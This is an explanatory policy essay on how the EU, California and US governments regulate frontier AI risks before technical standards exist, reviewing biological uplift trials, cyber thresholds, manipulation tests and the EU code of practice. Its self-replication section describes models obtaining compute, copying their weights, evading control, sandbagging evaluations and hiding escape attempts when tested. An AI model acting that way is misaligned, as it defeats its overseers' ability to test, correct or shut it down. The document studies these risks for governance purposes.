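# Governing frontier AI with placeholder requirements before technical standards exist

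## What placeholder requirements are and why governments use them

Several governments now require or press developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models to manage a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. There is no agreed way to measure these dangers or to decide when a company's safeguards are good enough. Governments have still made rules that name the dangers and leave much of the rest to be decided later.

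Read literally, a duty to "assess biological risk" covers both an afternoon in which one employee questions a chatbot and a year-long laboratory trial. A full technical standard would specify who takes the test (say, people with a biology degree and no laboratory training), what task they attempt, what baseline the tester compares them with (perhaps a second group that uses textbooks and the internet but not the model) and what result counts as a pass. Two competent laboratories could then test the same model and get comparable results.

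The bare duty is a placeholder requirement, meaning a rule that names a risk, or a measurable proxy for it, without specifying what method or result is sufficient, and that governments expect to replace with something better. "Placeholder" is a descriptive term with no legal meaning, and such a rule can be fully in force and backed by fines.

### The four blanks

A regulator could not tell whether a company had complied with the bare duty until somebody decided what the duty covers, which harms count, how to measure them, and how much a company must do.

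A rule must specify which developers and models it covers. The usual target is the frontier model, which *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines as a general-purpose system that matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Because that standard changes whenever a company releases a better model, lawmakers have used a stand-in, the amount of computation used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The EU's AI Act contains a compute threshold of this kind, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order, which has since been rescinded. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary and advises lawmakers to plan for replacing the metric itself as well as the number.

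The definition of the harm can be just as vague. "Biological risk" might mean an epidemic, the poisoning of one person, or a dangerous recipe that nobody uses, and a test designed for one of these will be of little use for assessing the others.

Most of the scientific difficulty lies in measurement. A capability test checks whether a model can do something dangerous or help a person do it. In the second case, testers measure uplift, which is how much better the person does with the model than with the other resources available. Uplift depends heavily on the person. A model might greatly improve a novice's chances of success without improving a specialist's. Schuett and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the field was still far from a rigorous science of such evaluations, and a year later Bommasani and colleagues also found that science lacking.

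Even with a perfect measurement, somebody would still have to decide what result is sufficient. Developers have partly done this themselves in safety frameworks, which set out how a company tests for severe risks and at what level of dangerous ability it will add safeguards or hold a model back. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024.

Technical standards normally come from specialist bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, and companies are free to ignore them. But when the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The EU is using a code of practice for frontier models until such standards arrive.

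A requirement can specify some details precisely and leave others open. As an example of a specific rule, Schuett and colleagues suggest requiring developers to evaluate a frontier system for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. This rule is precise about what a developer must do and when, but a company could comply by running a weak test and releasing the model whatever the result.

### Fixing the detail before people act, or afterwards

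Lawyers argued about gaps like these long before AI, but they use the word "standard" differently from engineers. In legal writing, a "standard" is a vague command, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", and a "rule" is a precise one, such as a limit of 70 miles per hour. Calling the vague command an "open-ended duty" is clearer, because "standard" can then refer only to the technical document.

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes precise rules from open-ended duties by when someone works out what conduct is acceptable. With a precise rule, the lawmaker does this before anyone acts. With an open-ended duty, everyone who wants to comply has to do it, and a court does it again afterward. Precise rules therefore cost more to write, while open-ended duties cost more to interpret and apply.

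A little algebra shows what follows. Suppose that fixing the detail in advance costs an extra *F*, and that it saves an amount *s* on each of the *n* occasions when somebody has to interpret the law or apply it. Advance detail then pays when

*n* × *s* > *F*.

Speed limits easily pass this test. *n* is enormous because millions of drivers face the same question every day, and *F* is modest because the dangers of speed are familiar. Rare and poorly understood situations fail it, because the lawmaker must do original research to write a rule that will seldom be used.

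Frontier AI looks like the second situation. Schuett and colleagues count only a handful of developers, and nobody yet knows which tests predict real harm. If cost were the only consideration, the open-ended duty would be the better choice.

Kaplow's other consideration supports the opposite conclusion. People are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires before they act. If a court decides this only afterwards, the judgment comes too late for the case at hand, though it may guide the next company. That is tolerable for ordinary accidents, but much less so for a danger that might kill a great many people the first time it occurs. The cost comparison also assumes that everyone knows what compliance costs. A developer knows this far better than its regulator does, and an open-ended duty lets it argue that an effective safeguard would be unreasonably expensive.

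### Making the company write the plan

Regulators who cannot write detailed rules themselves can require companies to write them. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) studied how governments had applied this approach to food, chemical accidents and pollution, and named it in *Management-Based Regulation*. Regulators can also control a firm's output, for instance by capping emissions, or its actions, for instance by requiring a particular filter. Management-based regulation intervenes earlier, when the firm is planning. The firm must identify its hazards, decide how to control them, monitor the results and keep records, but it can choose its own methods.

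Their food-safety example shows how this works. American meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry plants to analyse each stage of production and find the points where they could eliminate or reduce contamination. For each point, the plant sets a limit, decides how often to check it, and states in advance what it will do if a reading exceeds the limit. The plant does not need the government to approve its plan, but inspectors can review the plan and the records and take their own samples. A plant breaks the law if its plan is inadequate or if it ships contaminated food.

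Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice of regulatory method depends on two conditions. If the government can measure the harmful output cheaply, it can regulate the output. If firms are similar and their technology is stable, it can prescribe the technology. Management-based regulation is best justified when neither condition holds.

For now, frontier AI fails the measurement condition, and it meets the similarity condition only in part. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed design rules or uniform performance tests, and they recommend management-based regulation instead. But they are writing about all of AI, from self-driving cars to hiring software. The few companies at the frontier build rather similar products, though the technology changes from year to year. The variety of a general model's uses also does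 not rule out a common test for one named danger. Coglianese and Crum accept such tests for narrow applications, such as AI-assisted car brakes, and a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons is at least narrower than a test of everything a chatbot can do.

The main weakness of the approach is that a firm may write a good plan and not carry it out. In Coglianese and Lazer's model of this problem, *C* is the cost of planning and *M* is the firm's own net gain from carrying out the plan. The firm learns *M* only once it has planned, so beforehand it has just an expectation, *E(M)*.

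| | Carrying out the plan turns out to pay (*M* > 0) | Carrying out the plan turns out to cost (*M* < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning looks worthwhile (*E(M)* > *C*) | The firm needs no mandate | The regulator must enforce implementation |
| Planning looks wasteful (*E(M)* < *C*) | The regulator need only enforce planning | The regulator must enforce both |

A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires firms to look for ways to use fewer toxic substances, but does not require them to adopt any. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had found. That is encouraging, though the facilities were reporting on themselves, and the figure would count those that carried out only a few of their projects.

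Developers often have too little incentive to adopt safeguards on a frontier model, because delaying a release loses them revenue while most of the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe goes to other people. Requiring them only to write a safety plan would therefore achieve little, which is one reason to penalize developers that depart from their own published frameworks, as California's SB 53 does. But such penalties also give developers a reason to promise less, and a regulator cannot object that a plan is too weak without some view of what is strong enough. The law still doesn't define what is sufficient, and leaves each developer to do so in its plan. This matters less in meat processing, where an inspector can sample the product and find contamination that the plan missed, than in frontier AI, where no equally trusted test exists.

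Experience in environmental policy also justifies some caution. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash (2005) concluded that management-based strategies can yield positive results, but these are unlikely to be large or reliable enough for society to make such strategies its main approach.

### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues define principles as open-ended duties, such as keeping the risks of frontier systems at an acceptable level. They place principles at one end of a scale and rules at the other, and argue that policymakers should choose a position on it for each requirement separately. A requirement should become very specific only when people understand the risk well and know which behaviour reduces it. A strong need for legal certainty also favours detail. Whether the legislature, a regulator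 or a standards body should supply the detail depends on who has the expertise, who can update the text quickly and whose interests are closest to the public's.

They work through nine safety practices this way, and their answers vary by practice. Lawmakers could already specify which categories of information a developer must report about its models. Controls on training data should stay abstract, because nobody yet knows all the risks a dataset can carry. Overall, they recommend starting with principles under close supervision, urgently building up the regulator's expertise, and moving towards rules as good practice emerges.

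The recommendation rests on seven assumptions, which the chapter sets out openly:

- People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change fast.
- Many safety practices are immature.
- Developers are best placed to invent better ones.
- Developers' incentives diverge from the public interest.
- Regulators lack expertise and information.
- Regulators can nonetheless judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.
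- Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

If some of these assumptions are wrong, Schuett and colleagues say, a heavier use of rules might be better. They concede that misaligned incentives are a problem for rules too, since a company that cannot be trusted with discretion may also game a precise rule. The assumption about the regulator's ability to judge matters most and seems the least secure. A regulator can spot a careless test or a missing argument without being able to design a better one, but it needs a threshold, written or not, to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable.

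Regulation can also move from detailed rules to general principles. American nuclear regulators started with detailed requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after it became clear that the requirements were burdensome and had failed to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues point out that those regulators began with more expertise than the industry, because the military had developed the technology first. AI regulators are starting with less expertise than the industry.

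### Whether to act before standards exist

If a government does nothing until the science of testing matures, models will keep improving while standards bodies slowly build consensus among many parties. Bommasani and colleagues warn that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and in some cases irreversible harm. The usual method of regulating after the first disaster works poorly when the harm can't be reversed.

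Waiting may also hold back the research that standards depend on. Companies hold much of the evidence a standard would need, such as test results, near misses and records of misuse, and some of the evidence does not exist because nobody has looked for it. Coglianese and Lazer observe that firms skip searches whose expected private gain does not cover the cost, even when the search would have found something useful. Even a loosely worded duty to test and report makes them look. For this reason, Bommasani and colleagues recommend policies that generate evidence, including reports of harmful incidents after release. On this argument, governments cannot simply wait for the evidence before legislating, because legislation is one of the ways they get it.

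One argument against placeholder requirements is that they penalize companies for missing a standard nobody has stated, so companies have to guess what it is. Cautious developers assume it is strict and shelve useful work, while those with more appetite for risk assume it is lax and carry on. The burden therefore falls most heavily on the cautious developers, who need the requirements least. Schuett and colleagues list this over- and under-compliance among the drawbacks of principles.

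Guessing what a vague law requires is also expensive. When Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can handle uncertainty, they have in mind companies with millions of customers and valuations in the billions. A new competitor has neither, so the law's vagueness may protect incumbents. A poor early choice may also become locked in because changing it is too difficult. Bommasani and colleagues, drawing on the history of the internet, say that early governance decisions can shape a technology for a long time, which they take as a reason to make good decisions early. Someone who doubts that governments know enough yet to do so can conclude instead that they should wait and rely on ordinary liability law, although Coglianese and Lazer note that liability alone is sometimes too weak.

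The case for acting early is strongest for duties to test, record and report, because they produce evidence wherever the pass mark is eventually set and a legislature can relax them later fairly easily. Penalties that depend on an unstated pass mark are where the case for waiting is strongest. A government could impose the duties now and delay the penalties, but reporting duties would not stop a developer from releasing a model that its own tests had shown to be dangerous. How much vagueness is worth accepting to prevent such a release depends on how likely such a model is, and Bommasani and colleagues report that experts disagree about the probability of these risks.

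## What the rules leave undefined about biological, cyber, influence and self-replication risks

Governments only partly agree on which dangers to cover. In July 2023 several companies accepted the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice, requires every signatory to assess four specified risks. *California SB 53* (2025) has its own list in its definition of "catastrophic risk". President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers only cyber capabilities.

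| Risk category | White House commitments, July 2023 | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | Executive order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Covered, with chemical and radiological risks | Covered, with chemical, radiological and nuclear risks | Covered if a model gives "expert-level assistance"; same for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Not covered |
| Cyberattack | Covered, with a note that the same capabilities can help defenders | Covered if attacks are large-scale and sophisticated | Covered if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Covered, as "advanced cyber capabilities" |
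| Influence operations | Not covered; the examples of "societal risks" are bias and discrimination | Covered, as "harmful manipulation" | Not covered | Not covered |
| Self-replication and loss of control | Covers self-replication | Covers loss of control, with self-replication as one possible cause | Covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user | Not covered |

Even where the rules use the same labels, they cover different risks. SB 53 applies only to risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Its cyber clause also applies only when the model acts without meaningful human supervision. It probably would not cover a break-in where a criminal directs the model through each stage, because the criminal is supervising the model. The EU's definition would cover that attack if it was large and sophisticated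 enough.

None of the four documents specifies thresholds. Companies set their own under the EU code and SB 53, while the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the federal threshold using a classified benchmark.

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) surveyed what remains unsolved at each stage of managing such risks. They distinguish among a lack of scientific consensus, conflicts between AI companies' practices and established risk management, and failures to carry out what people already agree on. They also report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways someone might misuse their systems. That hampers testing, because a tester with no particular misuse in mind has no basis for choosing a task, a user or a measure of success.

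### Biological weapons

The EU's definition includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for people who want to develop, obtain or use these weapons, but puts no figure on "significantly". California's definition, in SB 53, covers "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing one, but does not define "expert-level". SB 53 excludes information that people can already find in much the same form somewhere other than a general-purpose AI model.

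In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) set out the choices a tester has to make and then made them for their own large study. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Most of the group worked at Amazon, which develops the Nova models, and the rest at Nemesys Insights, a firm that supplied expertise on these weapons.

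They define a biological novice as someone who has passed at least one relevant college course but has not finished a biology degree. Novices must plan an attack intended to cause at least 100 casualties. One group uses the model and another uses an ordinary search engine. A third group uses the search engine on the first day and revises its plan with the model on the second, which separates help in writing a plan from help in improving one. Experts who do not know which group wrote a plan score it for accuracy, completeness and chance of success. The model gives "material" uplift if it improves the plans by a statistically significant and meaningful amount.

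On one measure, model-assisted plans in several fields earned ratings equivalent to an expert's instructions, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. A model could therefore fail a test based on California's phrase but pass one based on the EU's. The study rated written plans, and a novice may still be unable to carry out a plan that an expert rates highly.

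Developers disagree about what to compare the model with. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's "High" threshold applies when a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Amazon compares its model with today's search engines. Reflection compared its model, Beam, with a rival's, the Chinese model Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices used one of the two models to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus.

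The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose that each new model improves a novice's chances by 10% over the previous one. A developer who compares each model with its predecessor will find a small change every time, yet after eight releases the novice's chances will have more than doubled (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1). A fixed baseline such as OpenAI's captures the whole increase, while a moving one measures how much a particular release adds to what people can already get. Both are reasonable to measure, and none of the rules specifies which one a developer must use.

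The word "meaningful" is also a problem. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) cites criticism that reasonable observers could disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" covered in OpenAI's first framework. OpenAI's later version defines the baseline and the user more clearly, but not how much improvement counts as meaningful.

#### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together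 model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without the filters that screen for dangerous requests. The researchers registered the trial in advance, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). With so few successes, the estimate of AI's effect is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters or more than doubling them.

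Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures suggest that AI may have helped. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through each task, even when they did not finish.

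The effect is much larger for tasks done on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and the models often did better alone than when novices used them. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. Whether a developer reports a large effect or none may therefore depend on whether it tests digital or laboratory tasks.

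#### Why a null result does not set a pass mark

If a regulator inferred from the trial that a model passes when it produces no statistically significant uplift, that rule would reward weak tests, since the easiest way to find no significant difference is to recruit too few people. Reflection's trial was small, covered one pathogen and produced no statistically significant result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices, but a small comparison between two AI models cannot establish that.

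A better rule would require the tester to show that uplift is below a stated limit, much as medical researchers do to show that a new treatment is no worse than an old one. The upper end of the confidence interval would have to fall below the limit. If the limit were a doubling of the success rate, the mid-2025 models would not have passed on Hong and colleagues' main outcome, because the trial was too small to rule out a larger increase (the interval reaches 2.62).

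The result also reflects the models available at the time. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at the research organisations SecureBio and RAND reanalysed the participants' chats and notebooks. Of the 60 people in the AI group who reached a planning step that needed only a computer, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had made choices that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) finished the task. Wrong advice from the models may therefore explain some of the failures that others had blamed on a lack of hands-on skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

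The trial also does not cover skilled users. Hong and colleagues point out that an expert can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, and they warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's co-authors argues that studies of expert teams are essential but will be much harder to run. Experts are hard to recruit, success is harder to define in original research than in a known procedure, and work on dangerous subjects needs closer oversight.

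Trials of this kind are also slow. The post puts the cost at $1.9 million, comparable to that of a leading biology benchmark, but a team of four needed more than a year, and developers launched four new frontier models during the trial. The EU code treats 20 business days or more as appropriate for most evaluations, about half the time the laboratory sessions alone took. METR proposes running a large trial perhaps twice a year and using it to check the cheaper benchmarks that companies run on each model in between. This would work only where a company can tighten safeguards after release, which rules out models published for anyone to download, because the company cannot take them back.

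To choose a pass mark, a government also needs some idea of how uplift relates to actual harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* offers one estimate. Its forecasters predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. These are opinions about an event with few precedents, but they give a government an estimate of risk to weigh against a model's benefits, which a test score alone does not.

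### Cyberattacks

The White House commitments cover how a model can help someone find, exploit or make operational use of software flaws. The EU code adds the scale and sophistication of the attack, and SB 53 adds the absence of human supervision. Testers must still choose the target, how well it is defended, how much computing power the model may use and how much a person may help. The code requires companies to prepare the model at least as well as the attackers they have in mind could, which is much more expensive if the attacker is a foreign intelligence service than if it is a teenager.

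The common kinds of evidence measure different things. A benchmark is a fixed set of exercises, often with known answers, so it is easy to repeat and a computer can mark it. A competition gives every entrant the same targets and deadline, and its ranking shows how entrants compare on systems that the organisers chose or built for the purpose. Neither includes a security team that notices the intruder and disconnects a server, and neither requires the attacker to turn access into money without getting caught.

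Test scores can also understate harm. A model that breaks into only 1% of the systems it tries, at a cost of $1 per attempt, would look weak on a benchmark, but someone with $100,000 could use it to enter 1,000 systems. Another model might solve 90% of the exercises at $10,000 each and do less damage. A useful standard would have to record cost and scale as well as the success rate.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their cyber risk thresholds differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has a High level for models that remove existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, and a Critical level above it. Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, which *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the April 2026 version, describes as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards.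 OpenAI's definition focuses on what the model can do for an attacker, and Google DeepMind's on the harm that might follow. A model could remove a bottleneck that few attackers face, or cause severe harm without removing one, so the companies could test the same model and disagree about whether it crosses a threshold.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced in 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, its upper threshold, in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, which showed significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. "Cannot rule out" is a cautious test, which is sensible when the stakes are high. But the result depends on the quality of the evidence as well as on the model. A company might fail to rule out a nonexistent danger because its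 tests are poor, or rule out a real one because its safety team is too easily satisfied.

Defensive use makes any limit on capability harder to justify. A model that can find software flaws for an attacker can also find them for the company that wants to repair them. The June 2026 order therefore creates a clearinghouse to find flaws and distribute repairs. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. A rule that kept such models off the market would deny them to these defenders too.

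Biology has some of the same difficulty, since vaccine researchers and weapon makers share much of their knowledge. But people without laboratory training rarely have a legitimate need for help making a dangerous virus, whereas almost every organisation with a computer needs to find its own security weaknesses. A cyber standard may therefore have to regulate who gets a capability and when. The order begins to do this by letting developers and the government choose trusted partners for early access. How long this head start should last depends on how quickly defenders install patches, which no test of the model can measure.

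### Influence operations

Of the four documents, only the EU code covers influence operations. It defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Testers have to decide whether accurate arguments count, whether a change of opinion is enough or the person must also act on it, and how long the change has to last. Their results also depend on the comparison they choose, since a chatbot may look powerful compared with no message but ordinary compared with a competent human campaigner.

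The greater difficulty is that the harm depends only partly on the model. A message that changes the minds of 1% of its readers changes ten minds if it reaches 1,000 people and 100,000 if it reaches ten million, even though the model is the same. Its reach depends on accounts, advertising money and recommendation systems, most of which the developer neither owns nor sees. The audience matters too, because ten changed minds have far more effect in a cabinet than in a national electorate. The EU code lists a model's reach, its number of users and the vulnerability of the social environment among the factors that companies should consider, but it gives no method for combining them with a test result.

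OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on influence risks in 2025. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion. The April 2025 version tracked only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it tracks risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Persuasion fits these criteria badly because influence campaigns usually work slowly, predate AI, and have effects that are hard to measure. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risk areas.

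Five months later Google DeepMind (2025) added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the level covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". The words "systematically" and "substantially" are about as open to interpretation as OpenAI's "meaningful".

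OpenAI and Google DeepMind now both cover harmful manipulation in their frameworks. OpenAI had dropped it from the list of capabilities it tracked under its own criteria, but included it in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet several legal requirements. The EU code is the likely reason, since California's law has no such category. Google DeepMind kept harmful manipulation in the April 2026 edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, although it had described the level as "exploratory" a month earlier.

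In new research, Google DeepMind (2026) tested manipulation on human participants. The researchers recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to receive material without AI, talk to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or talk to a model with less explicit instructions. They then recorded attitudes again and observed whether behaviour changed. They measured both how well the model manipulated people (efficacy) and how often it tried to (propensity).

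The distinction is useful because the two call for different remedies. A model that often tries to manipulate people needs different training, while one that manipulates people well but only on request needs controls on its users. Still, an experiment of this kind measures how a conversation affects a volunteer. Real targets haven't volunteered, may ignore the message, and hear from friends and opponents afterwards. The experiment can be used to rank models by persuasive power, but not to estimate how an election would have gone.

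### Self-replication and loss of control

The 2023 White House commitments referred simply to models' capacity to copy themselves. The EU code covers the wider danger that people lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists self-replication among the possible causes. The phrase "evading the control" of a developer or user in California's law could cover a model that never copies itself. It could also cover one that merely ignores an instruction, although the law's threshold of deaths or damage would exclude nearly all such cases.

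To copy itself and survive, a model would need several skills and the ability to combine them without help. Whether it would try is a separate question. The UK's AI Security Institute focused on the individual skills in RepliBench, which Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published in April 2025. They divided replication into obtaining money and computing power, getting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing them on a new machine and continuing to run there.

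Black and colleagues tested five models. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success within ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and on nine of 20 when given the hardest versions. The models could rent cloud computers but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up lasting copies of themselves. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving rapidly. Developers have replaced those models several times since, so the scores are now a historical baseline and are weak evidence of what current models can do.

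Scores on individual steps also don't reliably predict whether a model can complete the whole replication process. If replication took ten steps and a model succeeded at each 90% of the time, it would complete all ten on only about 35% of attempts (0.9¹⁰). But a model that can notice a failure and try again would do much better, and a human accomplice could pass an identity check for it. An end-to-end test would resolve some of this uncertainty, but it has to take place in a sealed environment with imitation banks and cloud companies. Making the test more realistic would also increase the harm it could do if it went wrong.

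Inclination to escape is the hardest of these to measure. A capable model may never try to escape, and a model that does try may choose a moment when nobody is testing it. The EU code requires companies to use methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators, for instance by deliberately doing badly. A tester can plant opportunities to escape and count how often the model takes them, but a count of zero could mean either that the model has no inclination to escape or that it recognised the test.

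Neither OpenAI's nor Google DeepMind's published list of thresholds has a separate level for self-replication. In April 2025 OpenAI placed it among its "research" categories, along with concealing capabilities, evading safeguards and preventing shutdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI does set a threshold for a related danger, AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches High if it is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, measured against those researchers in 2024. The April 2026 edition of Google DeepMind's list has Critical Capability Levels for machine-learning research and a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness, a model's ability to avoid oversight and to understand its own circumstances.

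Both approaches are substitutes for testing self-replication, the danger named in the rules. The substitution is reasonable, because a model that can do research and hide its actions would be harder to control, and self-replication is only one thing it might do. But a company could report that its model was below every threshold without having tested whether the model could copy itself.

### Which of the four is nearest to a technical standard

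Of the four risks, biological uplift is the closest to having a technical standard, at least for novices; a standard for expert users is much further off. Gupta and colleagues have published criteria for the participants, the attack, the comparison and the scoring, and Hong and colleagues have shown that a large blinded trial is possible. The main remaining disagreements are over which baseline to use and how much uplift to tolerate. A standards body could settle the first now, and a government could settle the second, without waiting for a scientific discovery. Some of the delay fits Ziosi and colleagues' category of poor implementation. Gupta and colleagues note that a review found no model report that met all the STREAM reporting criteria for chemical and biological tests.

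Cyber comes second, though it could arguably come first. A computer can check whether a break-in worked, so two laboratories could get the same answer within days without recruiting participants. A standard for running and reporting these tests is probably easier to write than one for biological trials. The obstacle is setting the pass mark, because a capability limit low enough to stop attackers would also keep that capability from defenders. The only threshold the US government is setting relies on a classified benchmark that outside laboratories cannot reproduce.

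For self-replication, standardised tests of the component skills are feasible. Pistillo proposes that bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization agree on a list of the smaller skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. The list would give companies common warning signs. The absence of a truly necessary skill would be good evidence of safety, but the presence of all of them would be much weaker evidence of danger. Nobody has a dependable test for the inclination to self-replicate in a model that may know it is being tested, and a standards committee cannot agree on one until researchers know how to build it.

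Influence operations are furthest from a standard. Laboratories could agree on a way to measure how much a conversation changes someone's mind, and Google DeepMind's experiment is a plausible start. To estimate harm from the result, a regulator would also need to know who will receive the messages, how often and from whom. The developer does not have that information when it tests the model, and often the person who will misuse the model has not yet decided those details.

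## How the EU fills the gap with a code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets out its safety duties for frontier models in one short article. Article 55 covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models whose advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Providers, the companies that put such models on the European market, must evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from intruders.

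The evaluations must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". No such protocols exist yet for the most severe risks, and a code of practice fills the gap until they do.

### How the code gets its legal effect

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, organised the drafting under Article 56. The Commission appointed independent experts as chairs. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. According to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 participants contributed, including the companies the code would cover.

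The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline and about three weeks before the duties began to apply. Under recital 117 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Commission could have imposed common rules if the drafters had failed. After publication, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the code was adequate. Under Article 56, the Commission can go further and give a code "general validity within the Union" through an implementing act.

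Providers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that Article 53(4) lets them do the same for the documentation and copyright duties that apply to general-purpose models more widely.

The "until" clause makes the code a placeholder by design, but it sets no end date, so the code can last as long as the standard takes to arrive. The code also carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard. Following a harmonised standard gives a provider a presumption of compliance that any challenger has to overcome, whereas following the code gives it only an accepted way of making its case. The code's objectives, in the *Code of Practice Explorer*, state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so a signatory could carry out every measure in the code and still be in breach of the Act.

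The presumption also covers only the duties that the standard covers. A standard on cybersecurity alone would cover one of the four duties, and Article 55 does not specify whether providers could keep using the code for the other three. The sensible reading is that they could, since otherwise a narrow standard would leave them with less guidance than before. Under Recital 117, the AI Office also has to judge a standard suitable before the presumption applies.

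### One model's path through the code

If a company trains a model that is much better at biology and programming than anything it has sold before, the most relevant part of the code is the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which requires the company to have a safety framework. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

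The company starts by identifying risks. It must include the four risks the chapter specifies, including biological weapons and loss of control. It must also consider a longer list, with risks such as major accidents and concentration of power, and decide which of them are systemic for this model. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. The chapter requires only that the number of scenarios and their level of detail be "appropriate". The choice of scenarios matters because it determines which attackers the company's tests must match.

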